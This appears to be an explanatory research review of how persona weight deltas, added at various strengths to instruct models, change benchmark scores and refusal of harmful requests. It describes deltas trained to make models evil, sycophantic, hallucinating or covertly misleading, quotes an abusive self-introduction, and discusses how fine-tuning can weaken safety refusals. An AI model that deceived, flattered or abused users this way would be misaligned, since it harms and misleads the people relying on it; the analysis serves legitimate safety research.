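# What persona deltas cost aligned instruct models in capability and refusal

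## What a persona delta is and how its costs are measured

A persona delta is the change in a chat model's weights caused by fine-tuning it on a character, a role or a personality trait. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which text a language model produces. The delta contains one number per weight, so anyone who has both versions of the model can subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and later add the difference back at half or double strength. This is appealing because a developer can train a trait once and then strengthen or weaken it without further training.

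A model's manner, arithmetic and refusals all depend on the same weights, so a delta meant to make a model more extraverted may also make it worse at word problems or more likely to help with fraud. A delta's capability cost is the drop in the model's reasoning, knowledge or instruction-following score, and its refusal cost is the drop in the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

Direct evidence comes from experiments that add persona deltas at a range of strengths. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) reports one such experiment, and *Persona Cartography* (2026) reports another, on six models. Much of the remaining evidence comes from ordinary persona fine-tuning, where researchers train a character into a model and test the result. This is equivalent to adding the persona delta at a strength of 1.

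### From text predictor to instruct model to persona

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trains a chat model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across about 15 trillion tokens of text. This gives it wide knowledge, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, Meta fine-tunes the model, or continues training it on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Some are conversations for the model to imitate. Others are pairs of replies, one better than the other, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to push the model towards the better reply. Post-training also includes safety training. The result is an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

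Post-training does not alter the architecture. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early instruct model, differed from its predecessor GPT-3 only through fine-tuning on human data. An instruct model therefore differs from the raw text predictor only in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and later changes to those weights can undo the difference. The difference in performance can be considerable, as when post-training raised the 8-billion-weight Llama's score on arithmetic word problems from 57.2% to 84.5%, though its score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 66.7% to 69.4%. The test settings may differ between the two stages, so these gains are approximate. Still, they fit the Llama team's stated principle that post-training should bring out what the model already knows rather than add knowledge.

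Persona fine-tuning is one more round of training on top of an instruct model. The simplest version trains on dialogues in the desired personality. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer method, starting from the instruct releases of three models. About ten first-person statements define a character. A teacher model reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the statements. DPO then moves the model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. The model then generates 12,000 transcripts, some of them reflections on its own character and the rest conversations with itself, and is trained on them.

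According to Maiya and colleagues, a persona changes the manner of the model's responses more than their content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama model declines in one flat sentence. The sarcastic version mocks the user's bodybuilding ambitions and suggests legal supplements, and the poetic version talks about rivers carving stone. Maiya and colleagues count all three responses as refusals. An automatic scorer might classify them differently, a question discussed below.

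### The arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the subtraction. They took a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task, subtracted the weights from before, and called the result a task vector. For a persona, with θ standing for the complete list of weights, the same step reads:

δ = θ_persona − θ_instruct

To use the delta, one multiplies it by a number α, the scale, and adds it:

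θ_new = θ_instruct + αδ

With α = 0, the instruct model is unchanged. With α = 1, the instruct weights cancel and the sum is the persona-tuned model, so ordinary persona fine-tuning is evidence about deltas. Values between 0 and 1 move the weights part of the way to the persona-tuned model, values above 1 move them past it, and negative values move them in the opposite direction.

A simple example is a toy model made of a single artificial neuron with three weights. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The last column gives its output for the inputs −2, −1 and 0.

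| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Persona delta δ | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | |
| α = 0.5 | 0.60 | −1.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| α = 1 (persona-tuned model) | 0.70 | −1.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| α = 2 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.80 | 0 |

The weights change linearly as the delta is scaled, but the output does not. Half the delta removes three quarters of the output, the full delta removes the rest, and doubling it has no further effect. Real models stack many layers of such units, mostly with smoother functions, but the same problem arises. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that addition is exact for vectors but the network built on those weights is highly nonlinear, so sums of deltas can have effects that no linear model predicts. Halving the loss of refusal measured at α = 1 is therefore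 not a reliable way to estimate the loss at α = 0.5, which might be much less than half of the full loss or nearly all of it.

### Which model to subtract

The formula subtracts the instruct model's weights so that the delta contains only the changes from persona tuning. Suppose the raw pre-trained version of the toy model had the weights 0.10, −0.60 and 0.30. Subtracting these from the persona-tuned model's weights would give 0.60, −0.70 and 0.50, a much larger delta than the one in the table. Only 0.20, −0.10 and 0.00 of it would come from the persona, and the rest would be the entire change from instruction and safety training.

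Adding half of this larger delta to the raw model would add half of the persona and half of the safety training. If the model then refused fewer harmful requests, an experimenter could easily blame the persona when the cause was the missing safety training. Adding the larger delta to the instruct model is no better, because it applies the instruction and safety training twice.

Papers do not always make the starting point clear. Sun and colleagues define their delta as the persona-tuned weights minus those of a "pre-trained model", but the model they subtract is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the caption to their personality scores also calls pre-trained. The term makes sense in that the model was trained before they tuned it, and their delta is a persona delta in the sense used here. But a reader who took "pre-trained" to mean the base model would think the delta contained all of Llama's safety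 training. Readers can identify an instruct model by its checkpoint name, which usually has an ending such as "Instruct" or "it".

### LoRA adapters

Many persona deltas exist only in compressed form. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way to fine-tune, low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. Their product has the same shape as W₀, and the layer computes with the sum:

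W = W₀ + BA

B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect. After training, BA is the delta for that matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, the setting that Maiya and colleagues use, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they have 524,288 entries, one thirty-second as many. Adding BA to the model's weights applies the delta, and subtracting it restores the original weights.

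LoRA has a constant that is also called α but is different from the scale. Hu and colleagues multiply BA by α/r, where r is the rank, mainly to avoid retuning the training settings when they change the rank. Maiya and colleagues set α to 128 at rank 64, which makes the factor 2, so adding one of their trained deltas at a scale of 1 means adding 2BA. Leaving out the factor would halve the delta without anyone noticing. Scaling both matrices is a similar mistake, because halving both B and A quarters their product.

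### The tests

Nine tests recur in the experiments on persona deltas and persona fine-tuning. The first four in the table measure capability, and the other five concern requests a model should refuse.

| Test | A typical item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A four-option exam question from one of 57 subjects, such as law or physics | Share of correct letters (guessing gives 25%) |
| GSM8K | A school word problem with several steps of arithmetic | Share of correct final numbers |
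| TruthfulQA | A question that invites a popular misconception | Share of true answers, by multiple choice or by a judge's reading of free text |
| AlpacaEval | An everyday instruction, such as drafting an email | Share of replies that a judge model prefers to a reference model's replies |
| AdvBench | A blunt order to do harm, such as writing malware | Share of refusals, often from a search for stock refusal phrases |
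| HEx-PHI | A harmful instruction in a category that AI companies' usage policies forbid | A judge model's harmfulness rating from 1 to 5 |
| BeaverTails | A question in one of 14 categories of harm | Share of replies that people or a classifier label unsafe |
| CoCoNot | A request that a model should decline or correct, or a look-alike that it should fulfil | Compliance rate on each kind |
| WildJailbreak | A harmful request, plain or in disguise, or a harmless one that resembles it | Compliance with the harmful requests and refusal of the harmless ones |

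These benchmarks are not interchangeable, even within a group. MMLU needs only one letter per question, while GSM8K needs a chain of correct steps. Small damage therefore compounds on GSM8K. If steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 98% of the time solves 89% of six-step problems, but at 96% it solves only 78%. A delta could plausibly lower GSM8K scores without changing MMLU scores. AlpacaEval's judge compares whole replies, so a persona's tone can win or lose comparisons even if the model follows instructions equally well.

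AdvBench, HEx-PHI and BeaverTails do not measure over-refusal, the refusal of a request that deserved an answer, so a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on all three. CoCoNot and WildJailbreak include harmless requests partly to catch this. CoCoNot also covers much more than dangerous requests. Many of its items ask questions that nobody can answer, rest on a false premise, or request something a text model cannot do. A higher compliance rate on these items is a fault, though not always a harmful one.

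### When a score misleads

A persona can fail a multiple-choice test without losing any knowledge. Suppose a sarcastic model gives C, the correct answer, the highest probability of the four letters but opens its reply with a joke about the question. A scorer that looks for a letter at the start of the reply gives the model no credit, while one that compares the probabilities of the four letters gives it full credit. The same delta could therefore show a large capability loss under one scorer and none under the other. Format matters even for models without a persona, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites earlier findings that the prompt format or the order of the answer options can change models' scores and even their ranking. On GSM8K, a character might write "a baker's dozen" where the scorer expects 13. Such errors are easier to rule out than most, and a careful study reports how many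 replies the scorer could not read.

Refusals are harder to measure, because an in-character reply may be neither a refusal nor useful help. In the steroid example above, a scorer that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would catch the original model's refusal and probably miss the poetic one. The poetic persona would then seem to refuse less often when only the style of its refusals had changed. The same search would record a refusal if a reluctant character protested that it really shouldn't give the instructions and then gave them. A villain might also agree enthusiastically but provide nothing that anyone could use. A judge model that looks for usable harmful content would not count that reply as compliance, but one that looks for willingness would. The first criterion concerns what the reply enables today, and the second concerns what a more capable model with the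 same persona might do, so researchers should state which one their refusal rate uses.

Even a correctly scored drop may have little to do with the trait, because any further training changes the weights, and that change alone can do damage. Ilharco and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a family of image classifiers. Subtracting task vectors from the largest CLIP model they tested lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, an unrelated set of photographs, from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding a random vector with the same magnitude in every layer lowered it by the same amount. This suggests that the loss came from the size of the weight change rather than its direction. In the language model GPT-2, however, a random vector did not affect text prediction, while subtracting a delta trained on toxic comments made it slightly worse.

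A random vector is a weak control for a persona because it doesn't come from training. A stronger control is an adapter trained by the same procedure but without a target trait. This control adapter captures the effects of the teacher model's style, the length of the dialogues, and any lack of refusals in the training data. A reviewer quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) raised a similar objection to a study of persona directions in weight space, saying it needed a delta from fine-tuning on general instruction data as well as a random direction. If a trait adapter lowers the GSM8K score by four points and the control adapter lowers it by three, the trait accounts for about one point.

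One point may also be noise. For a score S, as a fraction, on N items, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 95% confidence interval as S plus or minus

1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

The 95% confidence interval for a score of 84.5% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about 2 points either way. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, it is under 1 point. For a refusal rate of 90% on 100 harmful prompts, it is nearly 6 points either way, so a small drop in refusals is almost impossible to measure with so few prompts. Two models that answer the same items share much of the sampling error, so comparing them item by item narrows these margins somewhat.

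The formula covers only the choice of test items, and the Llama team treat it as a lower bound on the true variation. Most chat models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can score differently on two runs. Training again from a different random seed would also produce a different delta. Sun and colleagues repeated every experiment five times with random word choice switched on, which accounts for variation between runs of the same model. But they trained only one delta for each of their ten trait conditions, so they couldn't measure how much a cost would change if someone trained the same trait again.

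## Big Five deltas at twenty strengths: the effect on instruction following

Sun and colleagues trained persona deltas for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), one for a high level of each trait and one for a low level. They added each of the ten deltas to an instruct model at twenty strengths. This is direct evidence on how capability loss changes with a delta's strength, although instruction following was the only capability they scored in these models. A single delta had no notable effect on it, even at twice its trained strength, but five deltas added together lowered it.

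### Training the ten deltas

The training data come from *BIG5-CHAT*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 everyday social situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They kept one speaker's line from each and generated ten replies, one for each level of each trait. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the replies while smaller models steered its word choice towards the trait. The smaller models were trained on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores. Each trait level has 10,000 one-turn dialogues, with the same openings across all ten levels.

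Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each set and did the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They list no LoRA rank, so these appear to be full fine-tunes, in which any weight can change. Training was light, with about 470 updates for each Llama delta (three passes through 10,000 dialogues in batches of 64), and each run took around 40 minutes on two GPUs. Adding each of the ten deltas at twenty scales from 0.1 to 2.0 gave 200 merged models.

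Each model answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire for these traits, posed as interview questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters on a sample of 400 answers. The table gives the Llama results for adding and subtracting each delta at a scale of 1.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
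|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait delta added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low-trait delta added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait delta subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait delta subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

### One delta at a time

The trait scores followed the scale closely, with correlations above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 across all the scales, but it already ranged from 1.33 to 4.69 at a scale of 1, so doubling the deltas extended the range by only about 0.2 points at each end. One reason is that the scores at a scale of 1 were already close to the limits of the five-point questionnaire.

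The text kept changing as the scale increased, even after the scores had nearly levelled off. Sun and colleagues asked each model to introduce itself in 300 words. With the low-agreeableness delta at a scale of 1, the output included the statement that the model was "only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal". At 2.0, it included "you're just a pawn in my game" and a threat to "discard you like the trash you are". Neither passage is a failed refusal, because the request was harmless, but abuse is a worse response to that request than an ordinary self-introduction.

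Sun and colleagues found no notable difference in AlpacaEval scores across delta scales from 0.1 to 2.0. A model at 0.1 is almost the original instruct model, so the similar scores suggest that a single delta does little harm to instruction following.

The flat line rules out a collapse in instruction following, but I would not take it to rule out a modest loss, because the paper plots only one mean score per scale. If that mean covers all ten deltas, a ten-point loss from the low-agreeableness delta alone would move it by one point. The paper also cites tinyBenchmarks, a method for testing models on fewer examples, so it may have used a shortened AlpacaEval. With 100 prompts, a win rate of 50% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

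Sun and colleagues did find small losses when they moved the deltas to other models built on the same Llama. A Korean version did slightly worse on a Korean translation of AlpacaEval, and a version that reads images lost a little on MMBench, a test of image understanding. The persona delta may not be the cause of either loss. In the merges whose settings they give, they added the persona delta at 1.4 but kept only 0.6 of the Korean or vision tuning, and losing 40% of that tuning could lower the scores by itself. Both scores also stayed about the same as the persona delta's scale changed, which would be unexpected if the persona were causing the losses. A merge with 0.6 of the Korean tuning and no persona would show whether the reduced tuning alone explains the Korean loss.

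### Five deltas together

People have all five traits at once, so Sun and colleagues also merged five deltas, one for the high or low version of each trait, which gives 32 combinations. They tested these with each delta at scales from 0.1 to 0.5, and AlpacaEval scores dropped when the five scales summed to more than 2.0. In steps of 0.1, only the 0.5 setting exceeds that sum, so the evidence for this limit comes from one tested scale. They then capped each delta at 0.4.

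Trait control also weakened. The average correlation between scale and trait score fell to about 0.58, but using DARE to randomly drop half of each delta's entries raised it to 0.65.

Why would five half-strength deltas do harm when one double-strength delta did not? Perhaps they push the weights further from the instruct model. The distance is easy to estimate if the five deltas have equal length and every pair has the same cosine c, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Adding all five at scale α then moves the weights this many delta-lengths:

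α × √(5 + 20c)

If five deltas have equal length and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is 5 + 20c, in units of one delta's squared length. The 5 comes from multiplying each delta by itself, and the 20 from multiplying each by the other four. Sun and colleagues report cosines above 0.3 among their ten deltas. At exactly 0.3, five deltas at a scale of 0.5 move the weights 0.5 × √11, or about 1.66 delta-lengths. One delta at 2.0 moves them farther, 2 delta-lengths, and did no notable harm. If the cosines are near 0.3, distance alone does not explain the drop in instruction following.

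Sun and colleagues did not measure this; it is an inference that depends on how far above 0.3 the cosines are. At a cosine of 0.55, the five deltas would cover the same distance as the single one, and at higher values they would go further. Using distance also assumes that every weight is equally important, which is unlikely.

### What the deltas have in common

The damage could also come from something the deltas share. All ten come from training on short, casual replies to the same 10,000 openings, so part of each delta probably reflects that kind of conversation rather than the trait.

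Suppose each delta has a common part and a separate part, and that the separate parts are all at right angles to one another. At a cosine of 0.3, the common part is √0.3, or about 0.55, of a delta's length. When several deltas are added, the lengths of their common parts add up in full because those parts point the same way, but the lengths of their separate parts do not.

| Merge | Summed scale | Total distance | Distance along the common direction | AlpacaEval |
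|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delta at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 | No notable change |
| Five deltas at 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.10 | Within the limit |
| Five deltas at 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.37 | Drop |

Adding five deltas at 0.5 moves the model a shorter total distance than adding one at 2.0, but further in the common direction. In this simple model, movement in the common direction depends only on the summed scale, which also separated the good merges from the bad ones. The fit is suggestive, but it rests on only three settings, and conflicting traits could also impair a model for reasons unrelated to a common direction.

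The subtraction results give some independent support. If a low-openness delta contained only low openness, subtracting it should make the model more open. But in Sun and colleagues' table, subtracting the low-trait deltas left all five trait scores below the instruct model's, though they write that it raised them. Openness, for instance, fell from 4.24 to 3.44. The answers also contained disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". They suggest that subtracting a delta removes conversational ability that all the deltas share, as well as the trait.

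Two small experiments that Sun and colleagues do not report would test this explanation. The first would apply a single delta at strength 2.5, which should lower the AlpacaEval score if the common part causes the damage. The second would train a control adapter on SODA's original replies to the same openings, and this adapter would contain most of the common part.

### Whether reasoning survives

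Sun and colleagues also conclude that their deltas leave general reasoning undisturbed. They base this on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They found no significant differences between the hidden states of the original Llama and the persona-tuned models on GSM8K problems, but on the personality questionnaire the states grew less similar in deeper layers, especially after layer 16. This is evidence that training affected answers about personality more than the processing of arithmetic problems.

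The similarity between the hidden states is not evidence that the models still get the arithmetic right. Two hidden states of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by a vector 14% as long as either state. Whether that difference changes an answer depends on its direction and on how close the model was to choosing another number. The comparison also uses the text of the problems, but mistakes arise as the model writes its solution. It covers only a scale of 1, so it doesn't show what happens with a delta at 2.0 or with five deltas together. Running GSM8K normally and counting correct answers would have been a much better test.

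Li and colleagues had already measured accuracy after ordinary persona fine-tuning, using LoRA to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the same Big5-Chat data. The original model averaged 59.8% on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. After supervised fine-tuning, the ten versions averaged between 58.7% and 65.3%, and seven of them beat the original. On TruthfulQA, all ten scored below the original's 58.6%, with results between 50.8% and 56.7%.

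The mathematics results are reassuring, but the truthfulness results are not. Neither set applies directly to the deltas that Sun and colleagues made, because Li and colleagues used a model almost nine times larger. They also named the trait in the prompt for the tuned models but not for the original, so the prompt may have caused some of the change.

### Accuracy tests on later deltas

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, provide direct evidence on accuracy, though not for the Big Five. Their main proposal is a way to edit weights without fine-tuning, but for comparison they also made ordinary deltas for the same two instruct models that Sun and colleagues used. The traits were evil, hallucinating (making things up) and sycophantic (flattering the user). For each trait, they kept the setting that expressed it most strongly while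 a judge model still rated the replies as coherent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Evil delta added | 65.21 | 59.97 |
| Hallucinating delta added | 65.75 | 76.42 |
| Sycophantic delta added | 65.88 | 75.97 |
| Evil delta subtracted | 67.64 | 75.89 |
| Hallucinating delta subtracted | 67.36 | 75.59 |
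| Sycophantic delta subtracted | 66.96 | 76.72 |
| All three subtracted | 59.62 | 32.90 |

Adding the evil delta to Llama lowered its GSM8K score by 17 points but its MMLU score by only 3. The other two deltas also lowered MMLU by 2 to 3 points, but their GSM8K losses were small enough to be noise. A persona delta can therefore seriously damage arithmetic, though the amount depends heavily on the trait. It also depends on the model, since Qwen's evil delta reduced GSM8K by about 4 points and MMLU by almost nothing. However, the trait was weaker in Qwen, at 74 out of 100 compared with 96 in Llama, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

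The last row of the table resembles the five-delta result, but the loss is far larger. Subtracting the three deltas one at a time lowered the GSM8K score by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points, or about 3 points in all. Subtracting them together lowered it by 44 points, so adding up the separate losses would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Perin and colleagues also tried contrastive weight steering, which bears on the idea of a harmful common part. This method subtracts the delta for the opposite behaviour from the delta for the wanted one, so whatever the two have in common cancels. Compared with the plain delta, it raised the GSM8K score from 59.97% to 74.45% for the evil trait on Llama, but lowered it from 76.42% to 36.09% for the hallucinating trait. Cancelling the common part evidently does not reliably preserve capability, and at least some of the capability loss must come from elsewhere.

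### The missing refusal test

Sun and colleagues report no refusal benchmark for any of their merged models. They acknowledge that very low agreeableness or high neuroticism can make the tone "slightly aggressive", which seems like an understatement, since one model calls its reader trash. An aggressive tone doesn't show whether a model will comply with harmful requests, because a hostile model asked for malware might write it or might just refuse more rudely than before.

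Subtracting the deltas made the model add disclaimers about being an AI, so adding them may push it away from its usual assistant manner. If refusals depend partly on that manner, the deltas could weaken them whatever the trait. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to measure refusal rates. Perin and colleagues report none in their main experiments, though they warn that even benign edits may weaken safety training. *Persona Cartography* measures refusals, but with its own trait adapters, so its results don't show how much these ten deltas would weaken refusals.

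## Trait adapters on six models: benchmark scores and refusals, trait by trait

In *Persona Cartography*, Luke Baines and six colleagues tested how the same set of persona deltas affects both capability and refusal, which few other experiments do. They trained adapters that raise or lower each Big Five trait, added them to instruct models at various scales, and measured benchmark scores and responses to harmful requests. Their method modifies Open Character Training, which Maiya and colleagues had already checked for capability loss. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

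### From a written character to a delta

Open Character Training starts from a constitution, the short list of first-person statements that defines the character. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". For each prompt, DPO compares a chosen reply c from the teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, with a rejected reply r from the student (the model in training), and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

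−log σ(β × [log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r))])

Here π(c) is the probability the student now gives the chosen reply, π₀(c) is the probability it gave that reply before training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the probabilities must move before the quantity levels off. The quantity falls when the chosen reply gains proportionally more probability than the rejected one.

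This formula depends only on the difference between the two replies, so whatever they share has little effect on the weights. But these replies differ in authorship as well as character, so the student learns to write like GLM 4.5 Air while it learns to be humorous, and the delta contains both changes. Maiya and colleagues also add a penalty for moving the student's word probabilities away from their original values. This probably protects capability and refusals to some extent, because it discourages changes that the preference pairs don't require.

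Of the 12,000 transcripts in the last stage, 10,000 are reflections that the student writes in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. To test whether this stage helps, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write a first reply, then asked the persona-tuned model to continue from "Tell me more". They measured how well a classifier recognised the character in the continuation. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after the full method. Each adapter they release is a linear merge of one adapter from each stage, so each persona is already made by combining weight deltas.

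### What three characters cost

Maiya and colleagues tested three of their eleven characters on five benchmarks. The flourishing character puts the good of humanity first, the loving one is gentle and validating, and the misaligned one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The characters come from ordinary persona fine-tuning, which is equivalent to applying a delta at a scale of 1. The benchmarks were MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande (which of two words fits a gap in a sentence), HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) and ARC Challenge (school science questions). The table gives each original score as a percentage and each character's change in points.

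| | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
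| Loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

The paper concludes that only the misaligned character caused notable losses. That seems too generous for Llama, whose five scores all fell with both benign characters. The MMLU losses of 3.3 and 2.1 points look like noise mainly because the paper gives MMLU a standard error of more than 3 points. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a 67% score should be about 0.4 points. A standard error above 3 points is roughly right for a single one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the testing software probably averaged the subjects' standard errors instead of computing one for the overall score.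 With a standard error of 0.4 points, neither loss is likely to be due to chance.

Perin and colleagues' evil, hallucinating and sycophantic deltas also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 2 to 3 points. Across the two studies, five characters with little in common, trained by two methods, all produced nearly the same loss. This looks more like an effect of fine-tuning this particular model than of any trait. Qwen 2.5 7B showed no such loss on MMLU in either study.

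Qwen's other scores changed a lot, though. Both benign characters lowered its TruthfulQA score by about 7 points, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. All three characters raised its WinoGrande score, the misaligned one by 7.7 points. Nothing about giving bad advice would obviously make a model better at filling gaps in sentences, so the gain presumably comes from something in the procedure that all three characters share. Without a control adapter, we can't tell how much of the TruthfulQA loss also comes from the procedure.

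The misaligned character's losses are partly deliberate, because its constitution calls for advice that sounds plausible but misleads. Maiya and colleagues note that this put many subtly wrong answers into its training data. Training on the same constitution lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points but Qwen's by only 0.6.

All five tests were scored by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a character's chattiness couldn't hide a correct choice. The models therefore never had to write out their reasoning. None of the tests measures refusals.

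### Ten adapters and a control

Baines and colleagues kept the three stages and the rank of 64 but changed two things. First, they took their constitutions straight from the definitions of the Big Five. Each one states that the model is high (or low) in one trait and does not vary on the other four. Second, they had the teacher write the rejected reply as well as the chosen one, so the teacher's style should mostly cancel in the DPO formula and leave the trait as the main difference.

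The weights suggest that this worked. Suppose the adapter that raises a trait consists of a shared part s and a trait part t, and the adapter that lowers it consists of s and the exact opposite, −t. If s and t are at right angles, the cosine between the two adapters is

(|s|² − |t|²) / (|s|² + |t|²)

The cosine is negative only when the trait part is longer than the shared part, and on Llama it was negative for all five traits. The team also looked for the main directions along which the ten adapters differ. Along the first four, the raising and lowering adapters were on opposite sides of the instruct model, but this was not the case in versions of the pipeline without teacher-written pairs.

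That is a clear improvement on Sun and colleagues' deltas, which all pointed partly in the same direction. Subtracting the newer adapters also works as hoped. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, subtracting the adapter that raises neuroticism had a similar effect to adding the one that lowers it.

The eleventh adapter is a control. It went through the same pipeline with a constitution that tells the model not to vary along any of the five traits.

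The six models have between 4 and 32 billion weights. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the full set of tests, which consisted of MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice personality questionnaire called TRAIT, and free-text responses that judge models rated for personality and coherence. The two Qwen3 models (8B and 32B) and the three Gemma 3 models (4B, 12B and 27B) were tested only on TRAIT and MMLU, except that the 27B Gemma was also used in an experiment on frustration. The refusal results come from Llama alone.

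### How much scale the models tolerate

Each of the ten adapters shifted its own trait more than the other four traits, and that trait mostly kept moving in the same direction as the scale increased. *Persona Cartography* reports that single adapters caused little capability loss, and often none. It describes benchmark performance as preserved at moderate scales, but larger scales lowered it.

Baines and colleagues class the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K with their multiple-choice tests, which they score from the probabilities of the answer letters. If they ran GSM8K that way, the model only had to prefer the right option, not write out a solution, so errors that build up over several steps would not lower its score. A multiple-choice version might therefore miss much of a loss like the one from Perin and colleagues' evil delta.

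To test combinations, the team added five adapters to Llama at once, one for each trait, at random scales. MMLU accuracy fell as the sum of the five scales rose, though not very predictably. Accuracy probably fell little up to a sum of about 2. Beyond that, a loss became much more likely, depending on the mix of adapters.

Sun and colleagues also found a limit of about 2 for five deltas on the same Llama, using AlpacaEval. The agreement is encouraging because random scales provide much more varied evidence than the single setting behind Sun and colleagues' limit. But a scale of 1 is just the distance that training moved the weights, and the two teams trained their deltas in very different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same limit for a third method.

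The sum of the scales is also a crude measure of how much a merge changes the model. With adapters of equal length, scales α₁ to α₅, and a cosine cᵢⱼ between each pair, the squared distance that the weights move is

Σ αᵢ² + 2 Σ αᵢαⱼcᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over the ten pairs. The adapters did have roughly equal lengths. If they were also at right angles to one another, the second sum would vanish, and three mixes with the same total would move the weights by quite different amounts.

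| Five scales that sum to 2.0 | Distance, in adapter lengths |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 1.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.14 |
| 1.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.61 |

The real adapters are not at right angles, and some pairs are quite similar, which would widen the range of distances further. This may be part of why the sum predicted accuracy poorly. A plot of MMLU against distance would show whether distance predicts accuracy better, or whether some traits lower it more than others.

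Larger models lost much less MMLU accuracy as the adapter scale rose. Baines and colleagues suggest that these models might handle stronger adapters, or many more than five at once. That hope is reasonable, but one knowledge test is weak evidence for it, and the comparison is fair only if the adapters shifted the traits equally in large and small models.

### The control adapter changed behaviour too

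The control adapter was meant to be neutral, but it also changed the models' behaviour. It changed how often Llama apologises after a user wrongly says it made a mistake, and the change was almost as large as with the adapter for higher agreeableness. Without the control, the whole effect of the agreeableness adapter would have been attributed to agreeableness. On Gemma-3-27B, the control also affected how much frustration the model expressed over eight turns with an unsolvable puzzle.

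Two explanations seem plausible. An instruction not to vary on any trait may produce a personality of its own, perhaps a bland or guarded one, or the pipeline may change the model whatever the constitution contains. The teacher's style is probably not the main cause, because replacing GLM 4.5 Air with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher produced adapters that behaved essentially the same.

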